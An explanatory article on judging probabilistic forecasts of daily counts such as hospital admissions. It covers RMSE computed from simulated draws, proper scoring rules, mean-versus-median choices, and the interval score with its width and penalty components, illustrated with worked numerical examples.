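# Interval scores and RMSE for judging probabilistic forecasts of daily counts

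## What a daily count forecast contains and what a score must do

Hospitals, shops, call centres and health agencies forecast daily counts of admissions, sales, calls and deaths. Because tomorrow's count is uncertain, statisticians prefer forecasts that give a probability to each possible count. They judge those forecasts afterwards with a score, a number calculated from the forecast and the actual count, where lower is better. Two common scores are root mean squared error (RMSE), which reflects the distance between single-number forecasts and the outcomes, and the interval score, which combines the width of a forecast range with the distance by which outcomes fall outside it.

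A bed manager who wants to know how many patients will arrive tomorrow could use three kinds of forecast. A point forecast is a single number, such as 60. An interval forecast is a range with a probability attached, such as 19 to 118 with 90% probability. A full distribution gives a probability for every count from zero upward, and the manager can calculate the other two forecasts from it.

The range from 19 to 118 is a central prediction interval. Its ends are quantiles of the distribution, with about 5% of the probability below the range and about 5% above. Its nominal coverage, the share of outcomes it should contain, is 90%. Statisticians write α for the share left outside, here 0.1, so the ends are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles.

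Health agencies and researchers often publish more than a single interval but less than a full distribution. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) plots daily hospital admissions as a median line inside 50% and 95% bands. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which gathered American forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations from many teams, required a median and eleven central intervals, with nominal coverage from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that the Hub chose intervals over sorting outcomes into bins shared by every team because sensible bins were hard to design for an outbreak whose size varied so much between places and weeks.

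### Draws of the count

A Bayesian model rarely delivers its distribution as a formula. It delivers simulated counts. The modeller begins with a prior distribution for the unknown parameters and updates it with data into a posterior distribution. In the simplest model for counts the only parameter is a rate λ, the expected number of admissions per day. Stan's *Posterior Predictive Sampling*, a chapter in the user's guide to a programming language for Bayesian models, sets out the procedure:

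1. Draw a value of λ from the posterior.
2. Draw a count at random from the model, using that value of λ.
3. Repeat with a fresh λ each time.

The counts from step 2 are draws from the posterior predictive distribution, the model's probability distribution for a future count. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2019) reports that the number of draws is usually a few thousand or ten thousand. The values of λ normally come from Markov chain Monte Carlo, an algorithm in which each draw depends on the one before. Neighbouring draws are therefore similar, but as the run gets longer, the proportion of draws at each count still approaches that count's probability under the posterior predictive distribution.

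For example, nfidd's *Forecast evaluation*, a course session on infectious disease, forecasts daily symptom onsets in a simulated outbreak, with 1,000 draws for each future day. The first ten draws for day 23 are 9, 5, 5, 3, 5, 6, 3, 2, 2 and 4, and the actual count was 2. Every summary of the forecast is computed from the draws. Their average estimates the mean, the middle of the sorted list estimates the median, and other positions in that list estimate other quantiles. The share of draws above 100 estimates the probability of more than 100 cases.

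### Draws of the expected count

Step 2 is easy to skip, but skipping it makes the interval too narrow. If a modeller keeps the values of λ and never draws counts from them, the draws are of the *expected* count and vary only because the rate is uncertain. The actual count also varies around the rate. Even if the rate were known to be 60, there might be 52 patients one day and 67 the next.

The law of total variance, which Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, uses to split a forecast's variance, keeps the two apart:

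variance of the count = average variance at a fixed parameter value + variance of the expected count

Suppose the posterior for λ is a gamma distribution with mean 60 and variance 15, which is roughly what we would get from four days averaging 60 admissions and a prior with almost no information. In the Poisson model described below, the variance at a fixed rate equals the rate, so the first term is 60. The count then has variance 60 + 15 = 75 and a standard deviation of 8.7, while the expected count, λ, has a standard deviation of 3.9. A 90% interval runs from about 54 to 66 if it is computed from draws of λ, and from about 46 to 75 if it is computed from draws of the count. If the model is right, the interval for λ will contain about 55% of the observed counts.

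More data makes the mistake worse, because the interval for the expected count shrinks towards a single point as the posterior narrows, while the number of patients arriving each day still varies.

Software often gives the two kinds of draw similar names. In brms, an R package for Bayesian regression, `posterior_predict` returns counts and `posterior_epred` returns expected counts. brms' *Draws from the Posterior Predictive Distribution* notes that the counts have higher variance but that the two averages should be very similar. Confusing the two therefore barely changes a point forecast, and an analyst who checks only RMSE is unlikely to notice the mistake.

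### Poisson and negative binomial counts

The Poisson distribution is the usual starting point for counts. It has one parameter, the mean μ, and its variance is also μ. Real counts often vary more than that, because of weekends, outbreaks, cold snaps and whatever else the model leaves out. Statisticians call the excess overdispersion, and the standard remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which adds a second parameter φ, often called the size:

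variance = μ + μ²/φ

A small φ means a large excess. As φ grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the distribution approaches the Poisson. Drawing a rate from a gamma distribution and then a Poisson count at that rate gives a negative binomial count. This is the two-step procedure above, so the forecast in the last example was already negative binomial, with φ = 240. The excess there came from uncertainty about the rate, and more data would remove it. When the rate changes from day to day, the excess remains however long the record is, and the model needs its own φ.

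The interval of 19 to 118 comes from a negative binomial with mean 60 and size 4, which Bracher and colleagues use as an illustration. Beside a Poisson with the same mean it looks like this:

| | Poisson, mean 60 | Negative binomial, mean 60, size 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 60 | 960 |
| Standard deviation | 7.7 | 31.0 |
| Median | 60 | 55 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles | 48 and 73 | 19 and 118 |
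| Chance of more than 100 | under one in a million | about 10% |

A bed manager would care most about the last row. The case is invented, but the same error occurs in real data. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) reports that Poisson forecasts of weekly earthquake counts understated the probability of a busy week by a factor of 8.3, and that adding a single dispersion parameter removed the shortfall.

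The table also shows why "the centre of the forecast" is ambiguous. The negative binomial has a long right tail, which pulls its mean up to 60, while its median is 55. Either could be called the centre, so a forecaster who must give a single number needs to know whether to report the mean or the median.

### Calibration and sharpness

On days when a forecast gives rain a 70% chance, it should rain about 70% of the time. This agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, and a single day cannot prove such a forecast right or wrong. For a 90% interval, the simplest check is empirical coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval.

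Calibration alone is too easy to achieve. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round, the computer drew a state at random and then an outcome scattered around that state with variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew the state and issued the correct distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored the state and issued the long-run distribution every time, with variance 2. If a forecaster is calibrated, the probabilities they place at or below the outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1. This was true of both forecasters, so this check does not distinguish between them.

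The two differ in sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. The climatological intervals were about 41% wider than the ideal ones. Sharpness depends only on the forecast, so a forecaster can always increase it by stating narrower intervals, and it is useful only when the stated probabilities are reliable. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximising sharpness subject to calibration. This is a good aim for forecasters, but it does not specify how much loss of calibration a narrower interval justifies. A score that combines the two in a single number has to include that trade-off.

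### Proper scoring rules

It also has to do so without inviting forecasters to misreport. Write S(F, y) for the score when the forecast is the distribution F and the outcome is y. The score is a proper scoring rule if, for every pair of distributions F and G,

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] when Y follows G.

E stands for the expected value. A forecaster who believes G cannot expect a better score by reporting something else. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition, in 1956. Some older papers, such as Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*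 (2005), treat higher scores as better, which reverses the inequality.

Scores that break the condition can look sensible. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance of more than 100 admissions tomorrow, and the hospital scores the stated probability by its absolute difference from the outcome, which is coded as 1 if admissions exceed 100 and 0 if they do not.

Report 10%: expected score = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18
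Report 0%: expected score = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.10

The forecaster gets a better absolute score by giving a busy day zero probability. For this reason, Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, say that this score should not be used. If the distance is squared, as Brier did, the honest forecast does better, scoring 0.09 against 0.10 for the zero-probability forecast.

Lindgren describes an early improper score that tried to account for uncertainty by adding the forecast's own variance to the squared error. A forecaster who believes the negative binomial in the table would expect an average penalty of 960 + 960 = 1,920 for reporting it honestly, but only 960 for reporting the same mean with no spread. According to Bracher and colleagues, FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also used an improper score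 until its 2018/2019 edition. That score gave credit for probability placed within a tolerance of the observed value, which made the scores easier for practitioners to interpret.

### Consistent scoring functions

A point forecast needs its own version of the condition, because a forecaster with a whole distribution in mind must first choose which number to report. Write S(x, y) for the score of the number x when the outcome is y. The scoring function is consistent for a summary such as the mean if, for every distribution F and every number x,

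E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] when Y follows F and t is that summary of F.

Squared error is consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a better-informed forecaster can lose when the score does not match the summary she reports. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile, strongly skewed asset value. One forecaster, the statistician, knew the process and reported the true mean each day. Another, the pessimist, reported 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error, 5.07 to 7.61, but the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97. The statistician's absolute error would have been 0.86 if she had reported the median of the same distribution. Gneiting concludes that whoever requests a point forecast must name the summary or disclose the score beforehand.

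He also proves that a consistent scoring function becomes a proper scoring rule when it is applied to the matching summary of a full forecast distribution. Squared error applied to a forecast's mean is therefore proper, but it is not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean achieves the same expected score.

RMSE, the square root of the average squared error, has the same limit because it uses only the point forecast, which should be the mean. The interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the interval's width, is also proper and uses only the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the forecast. For the negative binomial forecast in the table, RMSE uses the mean, 60, and the 90% interval score uses the quantiles 19 and 118. The Poisson forecast in the table also has mean 60, so the two would have the same RMSE over any run of days, even one in which more than 100 patients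 arrived on one day in ten.

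## Computing RMSE from simulated counts

The Poisson and negative binomial forecasts with mean 60 get the same RMSE because the calculation reduces each day's draws to their average before it compares anything with the actual count. The steps are:

1. Average the draws for each day. This average is the point forecast.
2. Subtract the observed count to get the day's error.
3. Square the error.
4. Average the squared errors over all days. This is the mean squared error.
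5. Take the square root.

With x for a day's average draw, y for its observed count and n for the number of days:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) × sum over days of (x − y)² ]

The ten draws quoted earlier for day 23 of the nfidd outbreak average 4.4, and the actual count was 2, so the error is 2.4 and the squared error is 5.76. If the errors on the next two days were −1 and 3, the mean squared error would be (5.76 + 1 + 9)/3 = 5.25 and the RMSE would be 2.3 cases. In R, if `draws` is a matrix with one row per draw and one column per day, the RMSE is `sqrt(mean((colMeans(draws) - y)^2))`.

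The square root must come after averaging the squared errors over the days. Taking the root of each day's squared error before averaging gives the mean absolute error, which has different properties. Taking the root at the end returns the result to the original units, such as patients, and cannot change which of two models does better over the same days.

The average of the draws estimates the forecast's mean, so it has some simulation noise. With M independent draws from a forecast with variance v, this noise raises the expected squared error by v/M. For the negative binomial with variance 960, using 1,000 draws raises the expected squared error from 960 to about 961. Neighbouring Markov chain Monte Carlo draws are similar, which makes the increase somewhat larger, but it rarely matters with several thousand draws.

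Draws of the expected count make intervals too narrow, but they are safe to use for RMSE and make the average slightly more precise. In the earlier example with a gamma posterior for the rate, the average of 1,000 independent draws has a standard error of 0.27 patients for draws of the count and 0.12 for draws of the expected count.

### Why the mean is the best report

Suppose tomorrow's count Y has true mean μ and variance σ², and a forecaster reports the number x. The error splits into two parts:

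x − Y = (x − μ) + (μ − Y)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term, 2(x − μ)(μ − Y). The first bracket is a fixed number and the second averages zero, so the cross term vanishes in expectation, leaving

E[(x − Y)²] = (x − μ)² + σ²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance of the outcome. The forecaster controls only the bias, which is zero when x = μ, so the mean is the best number to report. Reporting a number 5 above the mean adds 25 to the expected squared error, whatever the shape of the distribution.

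This formula includes the variance of the actual count but not the variance of the forecast, which is why squared error is proper but not strictly proper.

Biases on different days cannot cancel, because RMSE squares the errors before averaging them. A model that is 10 too high on half the days and 10 too low on the others has an average error near zero, but its biases add 100 to its mean squared error.

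Even a perfect forecast has an RMSE above zero. For a Poisson count the minimum is the square root of the mean, so it is 7.7 for a hospital that expects 60 admissions a day and 24.5 for one that expects 600. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) describes the Poisson distribution as a simple but often unbeatable limit in retail forecasting, and points out that a traditional error measure alone does not show how much of the error is unavoidable Poisson noise. An RMSE of 24.5 could be the best possible for the large hospital and very poor for the small one, which also complicates pooling RMSE over regions of different sizes.

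One way to judge the size of a squared error is to compare it with the forecast's variance. In *Refining Epidemiological Forecasts with Simple Scoring Rules*, Moore, Rosato and Maskell (2022) forecast daily COVID-19 deaths and hospital admissions in England with negative binomial models. They computed squared error from the forecast mean and also divided each squared error by the forecast variance. If the model has the right mean and variance, this ratio averages 1. If the true variance is 300 and a Poisson forecast has the correct mean of 60, its variance is also 60 and the ratio averages 300/60 = 5, a sign that the forecast is far too narrow. The ratio is an improper score because a forecaster can push it towards zero by stating an enormous variance. Moore and colleagues accept this but defend the ratio as a diagnostic because it distinguishes overconfidence from excessive caution.

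### Averaging squared errors over the draws

The most damaging mistake in computing RMSE from draws is to do the first three steps in the wrong order. The analyst subtracts the observed count from every draw, squares the differences and averages all the squares, rather than averaging the draws first and squaring one error per day. In R the mistaken version is `sqrt(mean(sweep(draws, 2, y)^2))`, which looks as reasonable as the correct line.

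For day 23, the squared differences between the ten draws and the actual count of 2 add up to 98, so their average is 9.8 instead of 5.76. The extra 4.04 is the variance of the ten draws. This holds for any set of draws, by the same algebra as before:

average of (draw − y)² = (average draw − y)² + variance of the draws

The right-hand side is the improper score from the previous section, which is squared error plus the forecast's variance. An analyst can therefore use that score without deciding to penalize spread.

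Suppose admissions follow a negative binomial distribution with mean 60 and size 15, so that their variance is 60 + 60²/15 = 300. Over a long run of days, four forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast issued every day | Correct RMSE | Squared errors averaged over draws, then rooted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative binomial, mean 60, size 15 (the truth) | 17.3 | 24.5 |
| Poisson, mean 60 | 17.3 | 19.0 |
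| Exactly 60, no spread | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Exactly 77, no spread | 24.3 | 24.3 |

The correct RMSE is the same for the first three forecasts. The faulty version gives them different values and ranks them in the wrong order. It places the true distribution last, behind a constant forecast of 77 patients a day, which is 17 too high on average.

The predictive model choice criterion, which statisticians proposed in the 1990s for choosing between Bayesian models, adds up the squared errors and the predictive variances. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, in general, a forecaster who believes a distribution F does best under this criterion by reporting the mean of F with certainty. They also consider the version that averages squared error over the forecast distribution and find the same best strategy, which must be so if the two are algebraically the same.

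In a variant that is harder to spot, an analyst may compute a separate RMSE for each draw, treating it as one simulated series of days, and present the results as a posterior distribution of RMSE. Each value then includes the random scatter of that series as well as the model's error, so models with less scatter look better. If the draws are of the expected count, the scatter adds less (15 instead of 75 in the gamma example), and the amount shrinks as data accumulate. But it still favours the model whose rate estimate is less uncertain. Lindgren derives this result for Poisson counts in *Prediction scores*.

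Someone who has only the averaged squared errors can correct them by subtracting the variance of the draws, which gives 9.8 − 4.04 = 5.76 for day 23. Lindgren also gives this correction, but expects no gain in accuracy from it and warns that the result can be negative. Most software divides by M − 1 when it computes the variance of M draws, so the subtraction removes slightly too much. If the draws average exactly the observed count, the corrected squared error is below zero.

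Gneiting and Raftery describe a family of scores that use a similar subtraction. The first term is the distance between a draw and the outcome, raised to a power β and averaged over draws. The subtracted term is half the average of the same power of the distance between two independent draws. The score is strictly proper for β between 0 and 2, and β = 1 gives the continuous ranked probability score, a common score for whole distributions. At β = 2 the subtracted term equals the forecast's variance, which leaves the squared error of the forecast mean. This score is proper but not strictly proper.

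### Mean or median

RMSE is suited to a forecast's mean, but forecasters often publish a median, and sometimes no other point forecast. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub's format, for example, includes a median and eleven intervals but no mean. Evaluators may therefore put the median into the RMSE formula instead.

If the forecast distribution is correct, the cost is the squared distance between its median and its mean. For the negative binomial with mean 60 and median 55, this adds 25 to 960 and raises the RMSE from 31.0 to 31.4, which hardly matters. For small counts it matters a great deal. A Poisson count with mean 0.6 is zero on 55% of days, so its median is 0:

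| Point forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, the mean | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 0, the median | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1, the mean rounded | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The mean scores best on RMSE and the median scores best on mean absolute error, as consistency requires. The last row shows that rounding the forecast from 0.6 to 1 makes it worse under both measures, even though admissions are whole numbers.

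The median can also be the same for products whose expected sales differ enough to matter to a shop. *Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) compares Poisson counts with means of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. The median, which minimises expected absolute error, is 0 for all three, although over 100 days a shop would expect to sell 60 units of the first product and 5 of the last.

Analysts sometimes use the mean where the median is appropriate, and vice versa. Lindgren observes that applied papers often use the mean for absolute error as well as for squared error, which makes comparisons of absolute error hard to interpret. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) calls it incoherent to score reported means with absolute error, because forecasters who had known the score would have reported something else. Commercial software has the same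 problem. Amazon Forecast, an AWS service, originally used the median, the matching summary, for an accuracy measure based on absolute errors, but later switched to the mean.

The mismatch can change conclusions on real data. Held and Meyer were surprised to find that a naive method beat model-based one-step-ahead forecasts of disease counts on absolute error and absolute percentage error. They attributed this to the model-based forecasts being optimal only for squared error. A reader who saw only the absolute errors might have concluded that the model was useless.

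Using the median in RMSE is the opposite mismatch. Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) define RMSE with the predictive median in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*, which forecasts daily COVID-19 cases in the United States. They justify RMSE by its agreement with the squared-error loss they used to fit their models, but that is a reason to use the mean as the point forecast.

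*Bayesian calibration of adaptive-behavior SIR models for multi-wave COVID-19 incidence* (Barboza, Pasquier and colleagues, 2025) reports RMSE from both the mean and the median for four models of weekly cases in New York City. One model, which let transmission and people's behaviour differ between waves of infection, ranked third using the mean, with an RMSE of 2,102.6, and first using the median, with an RMSE of 1,067.7. Barboza and colleagues attribute the gap to strong asymmetry in the simulated epidemics.

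The median can have a lower RMSE than the mean because the derivation that makes the mean the best report assumes that the forecast's mean is the true mean. When a model gives too much probability to enormous outbreaks, those draws raise its mean, while its median may stay close to the data. A much lower RMSE from the median is therefore a reason to inspect the model's upper tail, and reporting only the median version would hide the problem. The New York comparison is modest evidence because it covers 24 weeks that were also used to fit the models, and its draws reflect uncertainty about the parameters but not the random variation of reported cases.

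The choice of measure may matter less on average than these cases suggest. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which different error measures gave only slightly different average rankings of forecasting methods. That is plausible where distributions are fairly symmetric, because the mean and median are then nearly equal. An average over many series could still hide large reversals among series of small, skewed counts. For a single hospital or product, computing the right summary from the draws takes little computation anyway.

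### One bad day

Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 5 patients on each of the first six days of a week and by 40 on the seventh. The squared errors add up to 6 × 25 + 1,600 = 1,750, so the mean squared error is 250 and the RMSE is 15.8. The mean absolute error is 70/7 = 10. Over the first six days alone, both the RMSE and the mean absolute error would be 5.

The single error of 40 accounts for 91% of the total squared error. Halving all six small errors would lower RMSE only to 15.3, while reducing the large one from 40 to 35 would lower it to 14.0.

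RMSE is never smaller than mean absolute error, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. Yohou's *Forecast Accuracy*, a page of software documentation, recommends using the gap between them to see how much occasional large misses dominate. RMSE² minus the square of the mean absolute error is the variance of the absolute errors, which here is 250 − 100 = 150.

Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on what happened on the seventh day. If 40 extra patients really arrived, that day probably mattered most to the hospital, and a measure that gives it little weight would be misleading. If a clerk entered a week's backlog under one date, the RMSE mostly measures the backlog. Correcting the data solves this, preferably by a rule set before anyone sees the forecasts.

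Rare large values also make RMSE unstable from one period to the next. *Point predictions and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2025) reports a new run of Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, with the same process and forecasters. The statistician who knew the process had an average squared error of 3.75, compared with 5.07 in Gneiting's run. Her average absolute error changed only from 0.97 to 0.95. That asset has a much heavier tail than most daily counts, but overdispersed counts show a milder form of this instability. For the negative binomial with mean 60 and size 4, a perfect forecast has a long-run RMSE of 31. Over 28 independent days, one standard error either side of the expected mean squared error corresponds to an RMSE between about 25 and 36.

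Mean absolute error is less sensitive to large errors than RMSE, but the point forecast that suits it is the median, not the mean. An analyst who switches to it therefore has to compute medians from the simulated counts instead of reusing the averages.

There are other scores for which the mean is still the best report. Gneiting sets out the general form, known as Bregman functions, to which every such score belongs under mild conditions. Squared error is the only one, apart from a constant factor, that depends on nothing but the difference between forecast and outcome. Another member of the family suits counts well:

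S(x, y) = y log(y/x) − y + x

On a day with no admissions, the first term is zero and the score is x. If the forecast and the outcome are both ten times larger, squared error is 100 times larger but this score is only ten times larger, so busy periods dominate it less. A single badly forecast day still has nearly as much influence as it does under squared error. With a forecast of 60, an outcome of 100 adds about 55 times as much to the score as an outcome of 65, compared with 64 times under squared error.

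### Kolassa's objection

Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating Predictive Count Data Distributions in Retail Sales Forecasting*, doubts that analysts should judge count forecasts by point errors at all. He calls mean absolute error and two rescaled versions of it "inherently unsuitable for count data". He also argues that stock control and other planning need the full distribution, not just a point forecast.

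These are separate complaints, and only the second applies to RMSE. The first is that absolute error pulls the forecast towards the median, which for skewed counts is too low on average and often zero. Squared error does not have this effect, and Kolassa recommends mean squared error, RMSE or a scaled version of it to anyone who needs a point forecast. Other writers have read the criticism more broadly. Deb (2021), in *Analyzing count data using a time series model*, cites Kolassa for the view that mean squared error is also inappropriate for counts, but still reports RMSE as one of several measures of fit, alongside three scores for the full distribution.

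The complaint about point forecasts in general is harder to answer, because very different distributions can have the same best point forecast. Kolassa compares a Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, both with mean 0.4 and median 0. For both distributions, the best point forecast is 0.4 under RMSE and 0 under mean absolute error. The chance of selling more than three units in a day is 0.08% under the Poisson and 2.6% under the negative binomial, about 34 times as high. A shop needs this probability to decide how much spare stock to hold. On daily sales from two European retailers, with 1,000 series each, Kolassa found that Poisson regression failed to capture the overdispersion and that even the better methods gave too little probability to high sales. RMSE would not have revealed either failure if the means were right.

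Some decisions do depend on the mean. If every admission costs a hospital the same amount, the expected cost is that amount times the mean number of admissions, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The mean is also useful for totals, because adding daily means gives the mean of the total, while adding daily medians usually doesn't give its median. Suppose a ward expects 0.6 admissions a day, with each day independent and Poisson. The median for each day is zero, so a manager who ordered a week's supplies from the sum of the daily medians would order nothing, even though the weekly total has a mean of 4.2 and a median of 4.

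*Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes this argument for retailers, who need forecasts for single shops to add up to the forecast for a region. In its example, sales of two products each have mean 2 and median 1.68. The mean of the total is always 4, but the median of the total is 3.42 if the two products' sales rise and fall together, 3.67 if they vary independently and 3.83 if they move in opposite directions. None of these equals the sum of the medians, 3.36. The paper concludes that squared-error measures such as RMSE are the only sensible way to evaluate point forecasts that must add up, unless the distributions are symmetric. According to the paper, the distributions of daily sales of slow-moving products are not.

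The same hospital can therefore need both kinds of evaluation. Its finance office can budget for the year from the mean forecast, and RMSE is a suitable check on it. A bed manager who wants enough free beds on 95 nights out of 100 needs the 0.95 quantile, which RMSE does not check.

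## Computing the interval score and reading its parts

The 0.95 quantile that the bed manager needs is the upper end of a 90% central prediction interval. The interval score judges that end together with the lower one. For an interval from l to u and an observed count y, the score is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α) × (l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α) × (y − u) if y is above u

If y lies inside the interval, the score is just the width, u − l. A count below l adds a penalty for overprediction, because the forecast was too high, and a count above u adds a penalty for underprediction.

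For a 95% interval α is 0.05, so each patient outside the interval costs 2/0.05 = 40. Two forecasts would score as follows:

| Admissions | Interval 30 to 70 | Interval 25 to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 55 |
| 75 | 40 + 40 × 5 = 240 | 55 |
| 85 | 40 + 40 × 15 = 640 | 55 + 40 × 5 = 255 |

The narrower interval gains 15 points on an ordinary day and loses 185 on a day with 75 admissions. If those were the only two outcomes, it would have the better average score as long as fewer than 7.5% of days had 75 admissions.

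In R, `(u - l) + (2/alpha) * (pmax(l - y, 0) + pmax(y - u, 0))` gives the interval score for each day in a series. The mean of these scores is already in patients, so it needs no square root.

Gneiting and Raftery trace the score back to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972), and many authors call it the Winkler score.

The most common mistake is to enter the coverage where the formula needs α. With 0.95 in place of 0.05, each patient outside the interval adds 2.1 to the score instead of 40, and the day with 75 admissions scores 50.5 instead of 240. Very narrow intervals then get very good scores. *interval_score*, a documentation page for the R package scoringutils, describes a function that uses the formula above but takes an interval range, such as 95, and calculates α from it. Some software can also multiply the score by α/2, which changes 240 to 6.

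### Why a miss costs 2/α

The multiplier looks arbitrary, but it is the only one that makes the 1 − α/2 quantile the best upper end to report. Only two terms of the expected score depend on u:

u + (2/α) × E[amount by which Y exceeds u]

Raising u slightly always makes the interval wider, but reduces the penalty only when Y is above u. The derivative with respect to u is therefore

1 − (2/α) × P(Y > u)

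The derivative is zero when P(Y > u) = α/2, which defines u as the 1 − α/2 quantile. Below that quantile the derivative is negative, so raising u improves the expected score, while raising it further makes the score worse. By the same argument, the best lower end is the α/2 quantile.

Counts are whole numbers, but the trade-off is the same. Take the negative binomial distribution with mean 60 and size 4, whose 90% interval runs from 19 to 118. The chance of more than 117 admissions is 5.14%, so moving the upper end from 117 to 118 adds 1 to the width and reduces the expected penalty by 20 × 0.0514 = 1.03. The chance of more than 118 is 4.93%, so moving to 119 would add another 1 to the width but reduce the expected penalty by only 0.99. An upper end of 118 therefore gives the lowest expected score.

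With a multiplier of 1/α, the best upper end would leave probability α above it. A forecaster asked for a 90% interval would then do best by reporting an 80% interval.

Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and wrote that they saw no obvious way to game it. The derivation shows that there is none, at least for a forecaster who wants the best expected score. The score is not strictly proper for a full distribution, because it uses only two of the distribution's quantiles, although Statnett (2026), the Norwegian grid operator, calls it strictly proper on its data science blog.

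### Two pinball losses

Neither end of the interval appears in the other's derivative, so the score must be a sum of two separate scores, one for each quantile. The standard loss for a single quantile is the pinball loss. If x is the forecast of the quantile at level τ, the loss is

τ × (y − x) if y is above x
(1 − τ) × (x − y) otherwise

For the 0.975 quantile, a count one patient above the forecast costs 0.975 and a count one patient below costs 0.025. This imbalance pushes the best report up into the right tail. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts using decompositions of the interval score*, write the interval score as

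IS = (2/α) × [pinball loss of l at level α/2 + pinball loss of u at level 1 − α/2]

If the interval is 30 to 70 and there are 75 admissions, the loss is 0.025 × 45 = 1.125 at the lower end and 0.975 × 5 = 4.875 at the upper end. These sum to 6, so the interval score is 40 × 6 = 240, as before. With 60 admissions, the losses are 0.75 and 0.25, so the score is 40 × 1 = 40.

If admissions rise from 60 to 61, the lower end's loss grows by 0.025 and the upper end's loss shrinks by 0.025. The total stays the same, so the score is constant inside the interval.

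Some authors include a factor of 2 in the pinball loss. Bracher and colleagues do this, so they divide the sum of the two losses by α instead of multiplying it by 2/α. Combining the loss from one convention with the multiplier from the other gives scores that are wrong by a factor of two.

A bed manager who cares only about running out of beds doesn't need the lower end of the interval. The pinball loss at level 0.95 scores only the upper end, so a poor lower quantile doesn't affect the forecaster's score.

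### Reading the width and the penalties

RMSE cannot tell the Poisson and negative binomial forecasts with mean 60 apart, but the interval score can. If the negative binomial with size 4 is correct, the expected scores are:

| Interval | Width | Overprediction | Underprediction | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, negative binomial: 19 to 118 | 99 | 4.9 | 22.1 | 126.0 |
| 90%, Poisson: 48 to 73 | 25 | 125.3 | 149.1 | 299.4 |
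| 50%, negative binomial: 37 to 77 | 40 | 10.8 | 25.5 | 76.3 |
| 50%, Poisson: 55 to 65 | 10 | 37.7 | 40.4 | 88.1 |

The Poisson forecaster's 90% interval is 74 points narrower, but its penalties are about 247 points higher. The interval runs from 48 to 73 and contains only 32% of the outcomes.

Even the correct forecast has penalties, because a 90% interval should miss on about one day in ten. Counts fall above and below the interval almost equally often, but the underprediction penalty is more than four times the overprediction penalty because the longer right tail makes the misses above the interval larger. For skewed counts, a larger underprediction penalty therefore does not by itself show that the forecasts are too low. The number of misses on each side is better evidence of whether they are.

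α determines how much the tails matter. Each patient by which the count falls outside the interval adds 4 to the score at the 50% level, 20 at 90% and 100 at 98%. In the table, the Poisson forecast's score is 15% higher than the correct forecast's at the 50% level and 2.4 times as high at 90%. Both versions of the score are proper, so either would put the correct forecast first in the long run. But when every forecast is imperfect, two proper scores can rank them differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. A hospital that plans for its busiest days should therefore choose a high coverage level, and should do so before looking at the results.

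At high levels, a few days can decide a comparison. A correct 98% interval misses on about two days in a hundred, and each patient by which the count falls outside the interval adds 100 points to that day's score. Scores at different levels are not comparable, since the same correct forecast scores 126 at 90% and 76 at 50%.

Much of a forecast has no effect on the interval score. With the interval from 19 to 118, a day with 20 admissions and a day with 117 both score 99. The score also doesn't depend on how the forecast spreads the last 5% of its probability above 118. Two models with the same 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles get the same score every day, even if one puts nearly all of that 5% below 130 and the other stretches it to 1,000, which would lead to very different emergency plans.

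Bracher and colleagues use the three parts to compare two influenza models, KCDE and SARIMA, over the 2016/2017 FluSight season. The models' one-week-ahead intervals had similar average widths, but SARIMA had larger penalties for misses. KCDE's 80% intervals covered all of the outcomes, while SARIMA's covered 88%. KCDE achieved the extra coverage with intervals that were hardly any wider, because they were better placed. Comparing coverage alone would favor SARIMA, since 88% is closer to 80%. A single season is a small sample, so the comparison illustrates how to read the parts but isn't strong evidence for KCDE.

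### Coverage and average width are not enough

Analysts often report coverage and average width separately, and prefer the method with the narrowest intervals among those whose coverage is about right. Gneiting and Raftery built a simulation in which analysts following this rule would choose the wrong forecast.

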